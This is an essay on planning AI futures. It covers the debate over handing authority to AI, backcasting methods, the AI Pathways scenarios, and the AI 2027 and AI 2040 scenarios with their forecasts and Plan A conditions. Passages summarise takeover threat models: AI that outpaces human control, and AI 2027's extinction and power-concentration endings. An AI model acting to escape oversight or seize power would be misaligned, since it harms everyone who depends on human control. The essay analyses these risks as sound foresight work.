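The same tension between good results and human control arose in a broader argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems that far surpass human intelligence). Her sources are unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. "Will" is a forecast and "should" is a preference, and a person can accept either without the other. Elon Musk, for instance, expects humans to become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, but NDTV Profit interprets this as a warning in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

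Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that human control would eventually cause deaths. Once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, they consider it irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to let it decide. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars are safer.

Opponents of handing control to AI care about who decides as well as how well things turn out. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes a fuller version of this view, in which making decisions is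 part of living well. On this view, a world run by benevolent AI systems would be worse than one where people decide, even if people decide less wisely.

Mills associated the handover view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. In the reply that NDTV Profit reproduces, he argues that people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the old case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He says that automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, can save lives but also eliminate jobs, and that AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision could improve faster than people can control. He also accuses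 rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

The comparison with cars supports handing some tasks to AI, but not handing over control in general. A car that drives more safely than its passengers still goes where they ask, so skill at a task doesn't give an AI the authority to choose the goal. The hard cases are those where performing the task also involves choosing the goal, as when an AI that allocates research money decides what matters.

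A group can make progress by ranking futures for one kind of decision at a time. Amodei, Altman and Wang all want humans in charge of government, but few of them would object to letting a car drive itself if that were safer. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cases in between, such as who directs research. People could also lose control without choosing to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying that his biggest fear is a world where nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. Mathematics full of unexplained proofs would be part of that world.

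### Recording disagreement as a partial ranking

After all this discussion, a group may be tempted to vote and produce one list from best to worst. A partial ranking is more honest. It records that one future is better than another only where people agree, and leaves the other comparisons open. In symbols, where ≻ means "is better than" and ≻ᵢ means "is better than, according to person i":

A ≻ B if A ≻ᵢ B for every person i

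The table gives three invented rankings of the four futures in the corners of the earlier grid. "Few" means the present number of results a year, and "many" means a hundred times that number.

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician who puts understanding first | Many, explained | Few, explained | Few, unexplained | Many, unexplained |
| Engineer who needs true theorems | Many, explained | Many, unexplained | Few, explained | Few, unexplained |
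| Student who learns by working on open problems | Few, explained | Many, explained | Few, unexplained | Many, unexplained |

The three people agree on three of the six pairs of futures. They all prefer many explained results to many unexplained ones, few explained to few unexplained, and many explained to few unexplained. So they want explanations whatever the number of results, but disagree about how many results to have. Work that makes proofs easier to explain would serve all three people. If explanations stayed scarce, a cap on the number of results would please the mathematician and the student but leave the engineer worse off.

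A single list would hide this. Suppose each person gives 3 points to their best future, then 2, 1 and 0. "Many, explained" gets 8 points, "few, explained" gets 6, and the two unexplained futures get 2 each. If five more engineers with the same ranking joined the group, "many, unexplained" would move from joint last to second, with 12 points against 11 for "few, explained". The list would change because of who was invited, even though the three comparisons everyone agrees on would not.

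Requiring unanimity also has a drawback, because each new person can only remove agreed comparisons, and one stubborn member can block them all. A large group may prefer to record each comparison that most people support, along with the count. A simple majority is risky, because a group can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With four futures, requiring more than three-quarters support prevents such circles. A circle would have at most four links, each rejected by fewer than a quarter of the group, so at least one person would have to accept them all. That is impossible for anyone who ranks the futures from best to worst.

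The group should write down the reasons for each open comparison and what would change people's minds. The engineer might move "few, explained" above "many, unexplained" if the experiment on Cohn's claim showed that unexplained theorems often mislead their users. The student's ranking might change if universities found another way to train people. The group should also date the ranking, because preferences can shift quickly. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before he signed the medallists' declaration, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

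## Working back from a future to its enabling conditions

After a group has ranked its futures, it still has to decide what to do. Suppose it prefers a future in which, in 2040, every published theorem has an explanation that people have tested. The group has to work out what that future depends on, then what those conditions depend on, until it reaches something that an editor or a head of department could do in 2027. This method is called backcasting, and it began as a response to energy forecasts.

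### Why energy planners began to work backwards

In the 1970s, most energy forecasters extended past growth to project rapidly rising consumption, and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) recounts that the energy analyst Amory Lovins instead assumed that future demand depends mainly on present policy. If Lovins was right, anyone who forecasts demand from past growth has already assumed the decisions the forecast is supposed to inform. He proposed describing a desirable future first and then looking for policies that would lead to it.

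WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* describes a government agency that expects road traffic to grow by 50 per cent in ten years. The agency builds more roads, which help the prediction come true. If it had set a goal of 20 per cent less traffic, it would have had to consider other policies. A university that expects ten times as many AI proofs could make a similar mistake by buying more proof-checking software without hiring anyone to explain the results.

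John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and set out six steps, which he later revised:

1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Turn that purpose into goals, constraints and targets.
3. Describe the present system, including its flows of materials.
4. List the outside factors that the study takes as given.
5. Construct scenarios that meet the goals.
6. Analyse their social, economic and environmental effects, and revise any scenario that is physically inconsistent or does too much harm.

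Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed working back from a future to study changes over 20 to 100 years. He wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not to produce blueprints. He added that people can also use the method to avoid futures they don't want.

The Swedish researcher Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting is most useful when a problem is complex and persistent, major change is necessary, and dominant trends are part of the problem. His other two conditions were that markets ignore some of the costs and that there is enough time to develop radical alternatives. The backlog of unexplained theorems fits most of this description. For example, someone who publishes an unreadable proof leaves the work of understanding it to others. The time available is less certain, because AI changes much faster than power grids do, so a group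 working on AI should expect to redo its backcast often.

Backcasting doesn't replace the baseline. Quist describes a version by Höjer and Mattsson that first compares the desired future with the best forecasts, and works backwards only if the forecasts suggest that future is unlikely. A backcast includes what the government could do, whereas the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* deliberately leaves out any action by that government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios.

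### A region that wanted to run on its own energy

Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, used backcasting to plan an energy system that would let the Danish Region of Zealand run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They mapped the 2008 energy system and estimated future demand and local resources before designing the 2050 system in detail. This order makes sense because future supply and demand are hard to specify without knowing the present system.

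| Quantity | Petajoules a year |
|---|---|
| Demand in 2008 | 96 |
| Demand in 2050 if it grows unchecked | 187 |
| Demand in 2050 with energy savings and efficiency measures | 75 |
| Local renewable energy available in 2050 | 129 |

Unchecked demand would exceed local supply by 58 petajoules, so saving energy is a condition for reaching the goal. Closing the gap would take just over half of the 112 petajoules the region could save, plus some more to cover energy lost in conversion. On its own, the forecast of 187 petajoules of demand would have suggested that the goal was impossible.

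The savings are necessary only because the region wants to supply itself. With enough imported energy, it could do without them, but Damsø and colleagues ruled out importing biomass because growing it might damage land elsewhere. A group should record such choices beside its conditions, because a condition that looks like a physical necessity may depend on somebody's values.

The region also had no significant formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan, so a useful list of conditions has to include who could act on each one.

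### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

A condition is necessary if the future cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the future always follows from it. A contributing condition makes the future more likely in at least some circumstances but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Many contributing conditions matter only as part of a package. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. The short circuit could not do this without the other conditions, and a dropped cigarette could start a fire without a short circuit. In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a package that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result.

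A group that considers one condition at a time can easily misjudge a package of conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the future with tested explanations comes about if and only if explanations are readable and readers have time to test them. Without intervention, the first condition has a 20 per cent chance of being met and the second has a 10 per cent chance, and the two are independent.

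| What somebody secures | Chance of the future |
|---|---|
| Neither condition | 2% |
| Readable explanations | 10% |
| Readers' time | 20% |
| Both conditions | 100% |

Securing readable explanations adds 8 percentage points, and securing readers' time adds 18. A funder who considered each gain separately might reject both projects, although securing both would add 98 points. If the funder can afford only one, readers' time is the better choice because it is less likely to come about without help.

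### How much difference a condition makes

To measure the effect of a condition C on a future F, compare the chance of F if somebody brings C about with its chance if somebody prevents C:

effect = P(F | do(C)) − P(F | do(not C))

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish changing something from observing it. An effect of 1 means the condition is necessary and sufficient for the future, zero means it makes no difference overall, and a negative effect means it makes the future less likely.

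In the example above, the effect is 10 points for readable explanations and 20 points for readers' time, since the future cannot happen if somebody prevents either. The gains over leaving things alone are smaller, at 8 and 18 points, because each condition might have come about anyway.

An expert essay in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Reinventing democracies' infrastructures can cut the likelihood of dystopia by 85%* makes this kind of comparison for AI. It puts the chance of a dystopian future above 95 per cent without a very large concerted effort and as low as 10 per cent with one, a reduction of about 85 percentage points. This is one person's judgment. The effort combines new democratic institutions, safer AI, international agreements and regulation, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show what any one of these would achieve alone.

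An observed correlation can't be used to measure the effect either. In a hypothetical set of 100 mathematics journals, half cover fields whose proofs are easy to explain and half cover fields whose proofs are very difficult to explain. Forty journals in the easy fields have a rule requiring explanations, but only ten in the difficult fields do. Readers can explain 80 per cent of papers in the easy fields and 20 per cent in the difficult ones, whether or not the journal has the rule. The rule is therefore correlated with readers' ability to explain papers, even though it has no effect on that ability.

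Readers can explain an average of 68 per cent of papers across the 50 journals with the rule, and 32 per cent across the 50 without it. The rule has no effect. The 36-point difference arises because journals mostly adopt the rule in fields where papers are already easy to explain. Comparing journals within the same kind of field would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had recorded the kind of field. Assigning the rule to journals at random would solve the problem more reliably, because each kind of field would then tend to be equally common in both groups.

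Forecasts that depend on a policy, like those from the 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, have the same weakness. To estimate a policy's effect, forecasters would need to imagine the same world with and without it.

Researchers can only estimate how a condition will affect a distant future, because they cannot run the years to 2040 twice. In practice, they can break the path from the condition to that future into links and test the ones they can observe sooner.

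### Building the list

Backcasting studies give little guidance on how to reason backward from a future. Quist compared four approaches and found that two had no separate step for this, while the other two had one but named no methods for it. A group can fill this gap with a short procedure.

Working back starts from an end stated as something people could check. In the running example, by 2040 every published theorem has an explanation, and at least two out of three readers have passed a test on it.

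Working back from a future means asking what must already be true a little earlier. For example, a future with a million theorems a year and three readers for each requires enough people for three million tests a year by about 2038.

**The group repeats the question until it reaches a step someone could take now.** If mathematicians are to spend six weeks a year on these tests, most universities must count testing as part of the job by about 2034. Before that, perhaps by 2030, at least one department must have tried this and found that its staff could still get promoted. A head of department could start the trial in 2027, so the group can stop there.

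Looking for a second route to the same future can show that a condition is unnecessary. For example, students could test explanations as coursework. A million students would need to do only three each a year, and professional mathematicians would not have to give up six weeks. The necessary condition is therefore that enough capable readers have time, whether or not they are mathematicians. The student route also requires somebody to find out whether students can pass the tests, and teachers to give credit for them.

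If a supposed second route to a future leads to a different one, the group should say so. For example, journals could test explanations only for theorems that other people use. That would take much less work, but it would lead to a different future.

Stopping too early leaves a condition such as "mathematicians value explanation", which nobody can act on directly. Going too far back has a cost as well, because the effect usually shrinks at each link. Suppose the department's trial raises the chance that most universities count testing as work from 10 to 25 per cent. If they do count it, the chance of having enough readers rises from 5 to 45 per cent. The effect of the trial on having enough readers is then:

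0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

The trial adds 6 points if both estimates describe real effects and the trial affects the outcome only by influencing universities. A national funder that could persuade most universities directly would have a larger effect, but it might not act until somebody had run the trial. The group should keep both actions on its list.

For each condition, it also helps to ask whose behaviour would have to change. *Backcasting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) recommends identifying which groups' values, premises or resources need to change, since the same proposal can please one group and annoy another. In its example, most private individuals would welcome higher minimum pay and shorter hours, but businesses would probably resist. In mathematics, students would welcome more explanations, but the people who lose six weeks a year to testing those explanations may not.

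This work takes longer than a single meeting. Researchers on SusHouse, a European project on sustainable households that ran from 1998 to 2000, planned to do all their backcasting in one workshop. According to Quist, it took up much of the project because they were still finding conditions while they wrote and assessed their scenarios. They also involved consumers, companies, governments and public interest groups. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, which reports on a workshop co-sponsored by the Dutch environment agency PBL, found that how large a role such groups should play is still a key difference between approaches.

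### Blocking an unwanted future

To reach a wanted future, people need every condition in at least one package. To prevent an unwanted one, they have to remove at least one condition from *every* package that leads to it.

A future in which nobody understands most new theorems could come about in at least two ways. Proofs could stay too long to read while universities reward people for results alone, or AI companies could keep their proofs secret and publish only a certificate that each theorem is true. Rewarding people for explanations could block the first route but not the second, because people can't explain a proof they have never seen. Requiring companies to publish their proofs could block the second route, but it wouldn't make long proofs readable or reward anyone for explaining them.

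It is better to find a condition that both routes share. Both might depend on journals accepting theorems without explanations, so a single rule requiring explanations would block them. But if mathematicians responded by ignoring journals and posting their results online, the group would have found a third route.

The group should also check whether blocking an unwanted future would damage a wanted one. If governments restricted AI systems that prove theorems, unexplained results would accumulate more slowly, but people could also lose the tools they need to shorten and explain existing proofs.

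### Conditions for two mathematical futures

The table compares the conditions for the two invented futures of 2040. In both, AI proves a million theorems a year and a program checks every proof. The judgments are provisional, and a group should expect to change some of them.

| Condition | If nobody understands most results | If every result has a tested explanation | Who could act in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
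| Results that a program can check | Necessary, because people trust proofs they have not read | Necessary as described, although people could check some short proofs themselves | Developers of proof-checking software, and journals that ask for code |
| Capacity to review explanations | A shortage contributes | Necessary, at three readers for each result | Universities, which decide what counts as work |
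| Rewards for explanation | Their absence contributes | Contribute, but compulsory coursework might replace them | Hiring committees, journals and conferences |
| Access to AI tools | Contributes if people mainly use the tools to produce more results | Contributes if people outside AI companies use them to shorten and question proofs | AI companies and public funders |
| Explanations that a specialist can absorb in a day | Their absence would be almost sufficient | Necessary, or nobody could test 30 a year in the available time | Researchers who can try to explain a sample of recent proofs |

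Machine-checkable results are necessary for both futures, so working on them alone would not steer mathematics towards either one. Wider access to AI tools could help bring about either future, depending on what people get credit for. Action research should therefore address access and rewards together, because anyone who studied access alone could easily misjudge its effect.

The condition about explanations needs the most caution because nobody has shown that it can be met for the hardest proofs. Experience with energy scenarios suggests that people can be too hopeful about unproven technology. In *The promise and the proof*, Gharde (2025) reviews 20 years of British scenarios and finds that some established measures to reduce demand worked while some new technologies did not. A workshop report from the Tyndall Centre (2026), where Gharde works, lists overestimates of carbon capture and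 underestimates of renewables among the recurring problems. Because the error can go in either direction, a group should look for evidence about each technology before relying on it or dismissing it.

### AI Pathways

An ambitious attempt to do this for AI is Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, which FLI's website dates to August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios that run to 2035, based on interviews with experts and several rounds of feedback. Each scenario had 13 contributors, including the economist Anton Korinek and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. (The Metaculus workshop of 2023 was also called AI Pathways, but it was a separate project.)

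In the Tool AI scenario, people build powerful AI systems that remain controllable and have limited ability to act on their own. Many are narrow, designed for particular kinds of work. They speed up progress but leave judgment to people. The scenario is a way to explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

The other scenario is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) aims to accelerate technology while favouring the kinds that make people better at defending themselves than at causing harm. The scenario relies on bottom-up coordination, infrastructure that protects privacy, and systems that can recover from failures.

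Foresight Institute chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely work out the details. It designed each to be plausible under specific conditions, and set out a timeline, enabling conditions, tensions and trade-offs for each. It describes the scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements". Policymakers can use them to ask how a proposal would need to change in each world, researchers to look for neglected questions, and funders to find places where targeted support would help.

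The main tension in Tool AI is between safety and speed, as Erkers discusses in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A company that limits what its AI can do may lose customers to one that doesn't. Foresight Institute therefore asked Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and contributed to the scenario, to stress-test the scenario's incentives, treatment of legal liability and plausibility. In *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre has since argued for supporting the scenario with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. These measures seem to depend on one another. For example, if only one country made its companies liable for harm, some of the riskier work would probably move elsewhere.

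Decentralisation has trade-offs too, because spreading a technology widely makes it harder to control. Erkers discusses combining the two pathways, but some of their conditions conflict. Strict limits on access might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, but would also leave a few companies or governments in charge. Participants in the 2023 workshop saw export controls on AI models as one of the two most promising policies for reducing risk, but expected that they might hamper open-source developers, as Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. Someone who wanted d/acc could consider that a serious drawback. Liability and better defences seem easier to combine with both pathways.

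Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about key milestones in each future. The eight people who wrote the best comments shared a $5,000 prize. That competition ended in November 2025, but people can submit forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios end. This is a good way to test early links while there is still time to act. But the forecasts estimate only how likely a milestone is, and one with a 5 per cent chance may matter far more to the final outcome than one with a 90 per cent chance. To estimate a milestone's effect, forecasters would have to answer each question about the future twice, supposing first that somebody had secured the milestone and then that somebody had prevented it.

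### What the spread of agents changes

Tool AI has moved further from the baseline since 2025 because developers have put much of their effort into agents. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 90 per cent of the company's code. The report gives only a 5 per cent chance to a plateau in which AI capabilities barely improve.

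In 2025, someone trying to bring about Tool AI could still have hoped to persuade companies to invest in tools instead of agents. Now companies would have to give up agents that already do much of their work. A more realistic condition might be that people can reliably limit what agents do and must approve any action with serious consequences. This would preserve human judgment, but the agents would be tools only in a loose sense. Supporters should decide whether this is still the future they wanted.

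The premise that narrow AI could supply most of the benefits also looks weaker, at least for mathematics. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose model, and narrow software then checked the proof. A narrow system might also have been able to find it, but nobody has put comparable effort into building one. The result suggests that general models can be very useful *as tools* when a person chooses the problem and a separate program checks the answer.

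The evidence for d/acc is mixed. Anyone can now download capable models, so AI has spread well beyond the companies that first built it. But the appliedAI Institute estimates that the EU controls only about 5 per cent of the world's high-end computing power for AI. Because people can download a model without being able to train the next one, a group updating the d/acc scenario should treat access to models and access to computing power as separate conditions.

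### Visions that skip the transition

The most common failure in this kind of work is describing an attractive future without explaining how to reach it. Quist quotes Vergragt and van der Wel, who warned in 1998 that "future visions alone are not enough" and that backcasting needs an operational plan for the present.

*AI in 2035*, by a blogger known as stdm, offers a hopeful alternative to stories of extinction and mass unemployment, but leaves for later what must happen, when, how and why. It also assumes that AGI is not imminent. The vision could still inspire people, and describing the future it aims for is a good way to start a backcast. But until someone works out the steps to that future, readers can't tell what to do or whether faster progress in AI would make it impossible.

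One way to detect this failure is to ignore the ending and ask what happens next year. If no particular person or group does anything, the transition is missing. Another is to find sentences in which "society" or "humanity" decides something, replace those words with the people who would have to act, and ask why they would do it, who would pay, and who would try to stop them. A long gap between dates is also suspicious, especially if it separates a small experiment from a worldwide practice.

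The path to tested explanations has this problem between 2030 and 2034. One department completes a successful trial, then most universities adopt the practice, but the group hasn't explained why they would. Perhaps research funders would pay for the time, or students would prefer universities where people could explain their results. Each answer adds a condition that somebody could investigate, and if none holds up, the group will need another path.

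## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a forecast and a recommendation by the same authors

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to avoid leaving out transitions in its two long scenarios. They go year by year, and sometimes month by month, so a reader can ask who took each step and why. AI 2027 (April 2025) describes what its authors thought could well happen, and AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) describes what they think should happen.

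### How the authors built AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027. Each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion, and the result is superintelligence. The story has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, summarise as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, not recommendation.

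They based the story on numerical forecasts published alongside it. In one method, "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for each way the real job is harder than the test. Another extended METR's trend in time horizons.

To estimate what would happen next, the authors used a multiplier. If a stage of research would take people T years and AI makes research m times as fast, the stage takes T/m years. The total for several stages is:

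T₁/m₁ + T₂/m₂ + T₃/m₃ + …

By the time OpenBrain has Agent-4, the research speed multiplier m is 50, so a year of research takes about a week. In an invented example, if three stages would each take two years without AI, multipliers of 2, 10 and 50 would shorten them to 1, 0.2 and 0.04 years, for a total of about 15 months instead of six years. The first stage takes 12 of those 15 months, so the total depends mainly on how much AI helps at the beginning, which is also what people can measure first.

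Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step in the story was the authors' best guess about what would happen next. A story written this way can still be improbable as a whole, even though each step is believable.

### How likely they thought it was

The authors did not expect events to follow the story's schedule. Co-author Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

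The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose someone gives 2026 a 5 per cent chance, 2027 a 25 per cent chance and 2028 a 22 per cent chance, and spreads the other 48 per cent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

Other members of the team expected slower progress, so Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, which means about a 20 per cent chance that events move at least that fast. The full story is less likely because it also includes details such as the goals its fictional AI develops. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland recalls that the authors gave those goals perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. If speed and goals are independent, the chance of both is 2 to 4 per cent.

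AI 2027 as a whole was therefore plausible but not probable, even to its authors. However, in August 2026 Kokotajlo thought the broader claim, that AI would automate AI research within several years, would probably come true by 2030.

### How its dates have held up

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They averaged by category so that computing power, which was mostly on schedule and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. This made their forecast look worse, since the simple mean of all 15 predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84.

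They then used the result to revise the scenario's dates. The scenario had the intelligence explosion starting in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ending 33 months after publication. Dividing both intervals by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated that the explosion would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

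The table adds what people knew by late 2026.

| Measure | AI 2027 or its model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
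| Speedup of AI research due to AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | About 1.8 times at Anthropic in October |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate in 2026 | $55 billion | About $68 billion in the third quarter |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Less than 27 hours in November |

The 1.8 counts only the part of METR's estimated twofold speedup that METR attributed to AI, and the estimate covers only one company. The revenue figure is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). METR's 27-hour time horizon was for 50 per cent success, so the 80 per cent horizon must have been shorter.

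The authors were about right on the speedup and underestimated revenue, but they greatly overestimated how fast test scores and time horizons would rise. The speedup is probably the most important of these results, because the total time depends heavily on the early multiplier.

An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track in April. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine were too early to test. This count gives easy predictions the same weight as hard ones. In their own grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some passages were already true when they published them.

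The authors' expectations moved later, then returned to where they began. Kokotajlo's median lengthened to 2030 in late 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added data on revenue and research speed to the model and shortened the forecast slightly. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. A group that had dropped the scenario a year earlier, when its authors seemed to be retreating from it, would have had to start using it again. The most important claims are about 2027, so nobody can score them yet.

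### The path to 2040

*AI 2027* was a forecast. In announcing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes the new scenario as what should happen, though plausible enough to aim for. The scenario assumes that the US government makes good choices, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests, including by trying to thwart the United States.

The story begins with companies on course to build superintelligence in 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates debate five plans, which Kokotajlo lists from fastest to slowest.

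| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race at full speed | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using part of its lead of about six months | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Agrees on a slowdown that each side can verify | Yes |
| S | Agrees to stop developing more capable AI, at least for some years | Yes |

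The winner chooses Plan A. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are, stop training new models for a while, and negotiate. They resume training in 2030 under a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In 2040, once alignment is solved, the world builds superintelligence.

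Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles for the agreement: it should buy time, make AI research totally transparent (although conversations with chatbots would stay private), spread AI widely so that no company or country has a monopoly, and be reversible in case it collapses. He thinks wide access follows mostly from slower progress and open research, because both help other companies and countries catch up.

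The slowdown is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, and change would still be faster than anything people have experienced. The economy doubles roughly every year, countries have to cap its growth, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else.

### Scenario scrutiny

The authors wrote a story instead of an ordinary policy paper to test their own proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method, which is to try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. If nobody can write such a scenario, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

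Some proposals turn out to have no content. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good, but its supporters may have no idea who would build what. Others stop too early. If the plan is to beat China to AGI, somebody has to decide what to do with the year before China catches up. A third group of proposals never touches the main problem. The authors imagine OpenBrain deciding whether to shut down an AI that it doesn't trust, with a Chinese rival two months behind, and they find it hard to see how a law on legal liability would change the decision. (They accept that liability might help in other scenarios.)

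They also ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever serves their own interests. For example, a story about a journal that rejects unexplained proofs has to include a reason for authors not to submit their work elsewhere.

Scenario scrutiny changed Plan A. The authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the scene, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. They also gave verification a higher priority in their recommendations.

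A successful story shows that a policy is plausible, not that it will probably work or that it is better than the alternatives. The authors compare such a story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but shouldn't treat as enough reason to award the contract. They also warn that people overrate the chance of anything they have imagined in detail, and they include their own scenarios in this warning.

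A story can't test its own assumptions, either. Plan A depicts a wise American government, but that isn't evidence that a real one would be wise. One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that some leaders act from ego or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic than it looks. The review *Plan A by AI 2040*, which largely endorses the plan, predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand than the one in the story.

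Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games that include someone whose job is to break the plan. He told Lawfare about a Japanese exercise before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans hid a fleet to the north and wrecked the attackers. The planners dismissed the result because they wrongly thought the Americans did not know about the attack, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way.

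### The conditions Plan A depends on

Plan A's conditions are scattered through the story, its supplements and the authors' interviews. The table lists the main ones and what researchers could find out about each now.

| Condition | Why Plan A needs it | Researchable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Political will in the United States | Somebody has to propose the deal | Partly, by studying which versions politicians and voters would accept |
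| China's agreement | A rival that keeps racing would end the slowdown | Partly, with experts on Chinese politics |
| Control of AI chips | Each side must know where nearly all of them are | Yes, through sales records and chip tracking |
| Verification | Neither side trusts the other | Yes, by building and attacking the devices |
| Weak covert projects | A secret programme could win the race | Yes, through modelling and work on preventing theft of AI models |
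| Slower algorithmic progress | Better algorithms make a few hidden chips more dangerous | Yes, by measuring how far progress depends on large experiments |
| People who can understand published research | Transparency achieves little if nobody notices a dangerous method | Yes, in trials with reviewers |
| AI at expert level that people can control | It has to do the alignment research | Partly, because researchers can study only today's models |
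| A deal that lasts about a decade | The work takes that long | Partly, by studying past treaties |
| A way to undo the build-up of chips | The deal may collapse | Yes, for the equipment, but not for whether leaders would use it |

Verification is probably the best place to start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the necessary technology is one or two years away. One device would let a data centre serve customers but make training new models there very inefficient, for example by limiting the connections between chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors estimate an initial cost of less than $10 billion. The devices would also be useful under other plans, so the work wouldn't be wasted if Plan A failed.

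**Covert projects** depend on a number that nobody knows well. The authors expect to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, so a country might hide 1.5 per cent. They calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If cutting computing power by a factor of ten makes an intelligence explosion s times slower, and the same pattern holds for larger cuts, cutting it by a factor of k makes the explosion slower by a factor of:

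s^(log₁₀ k)

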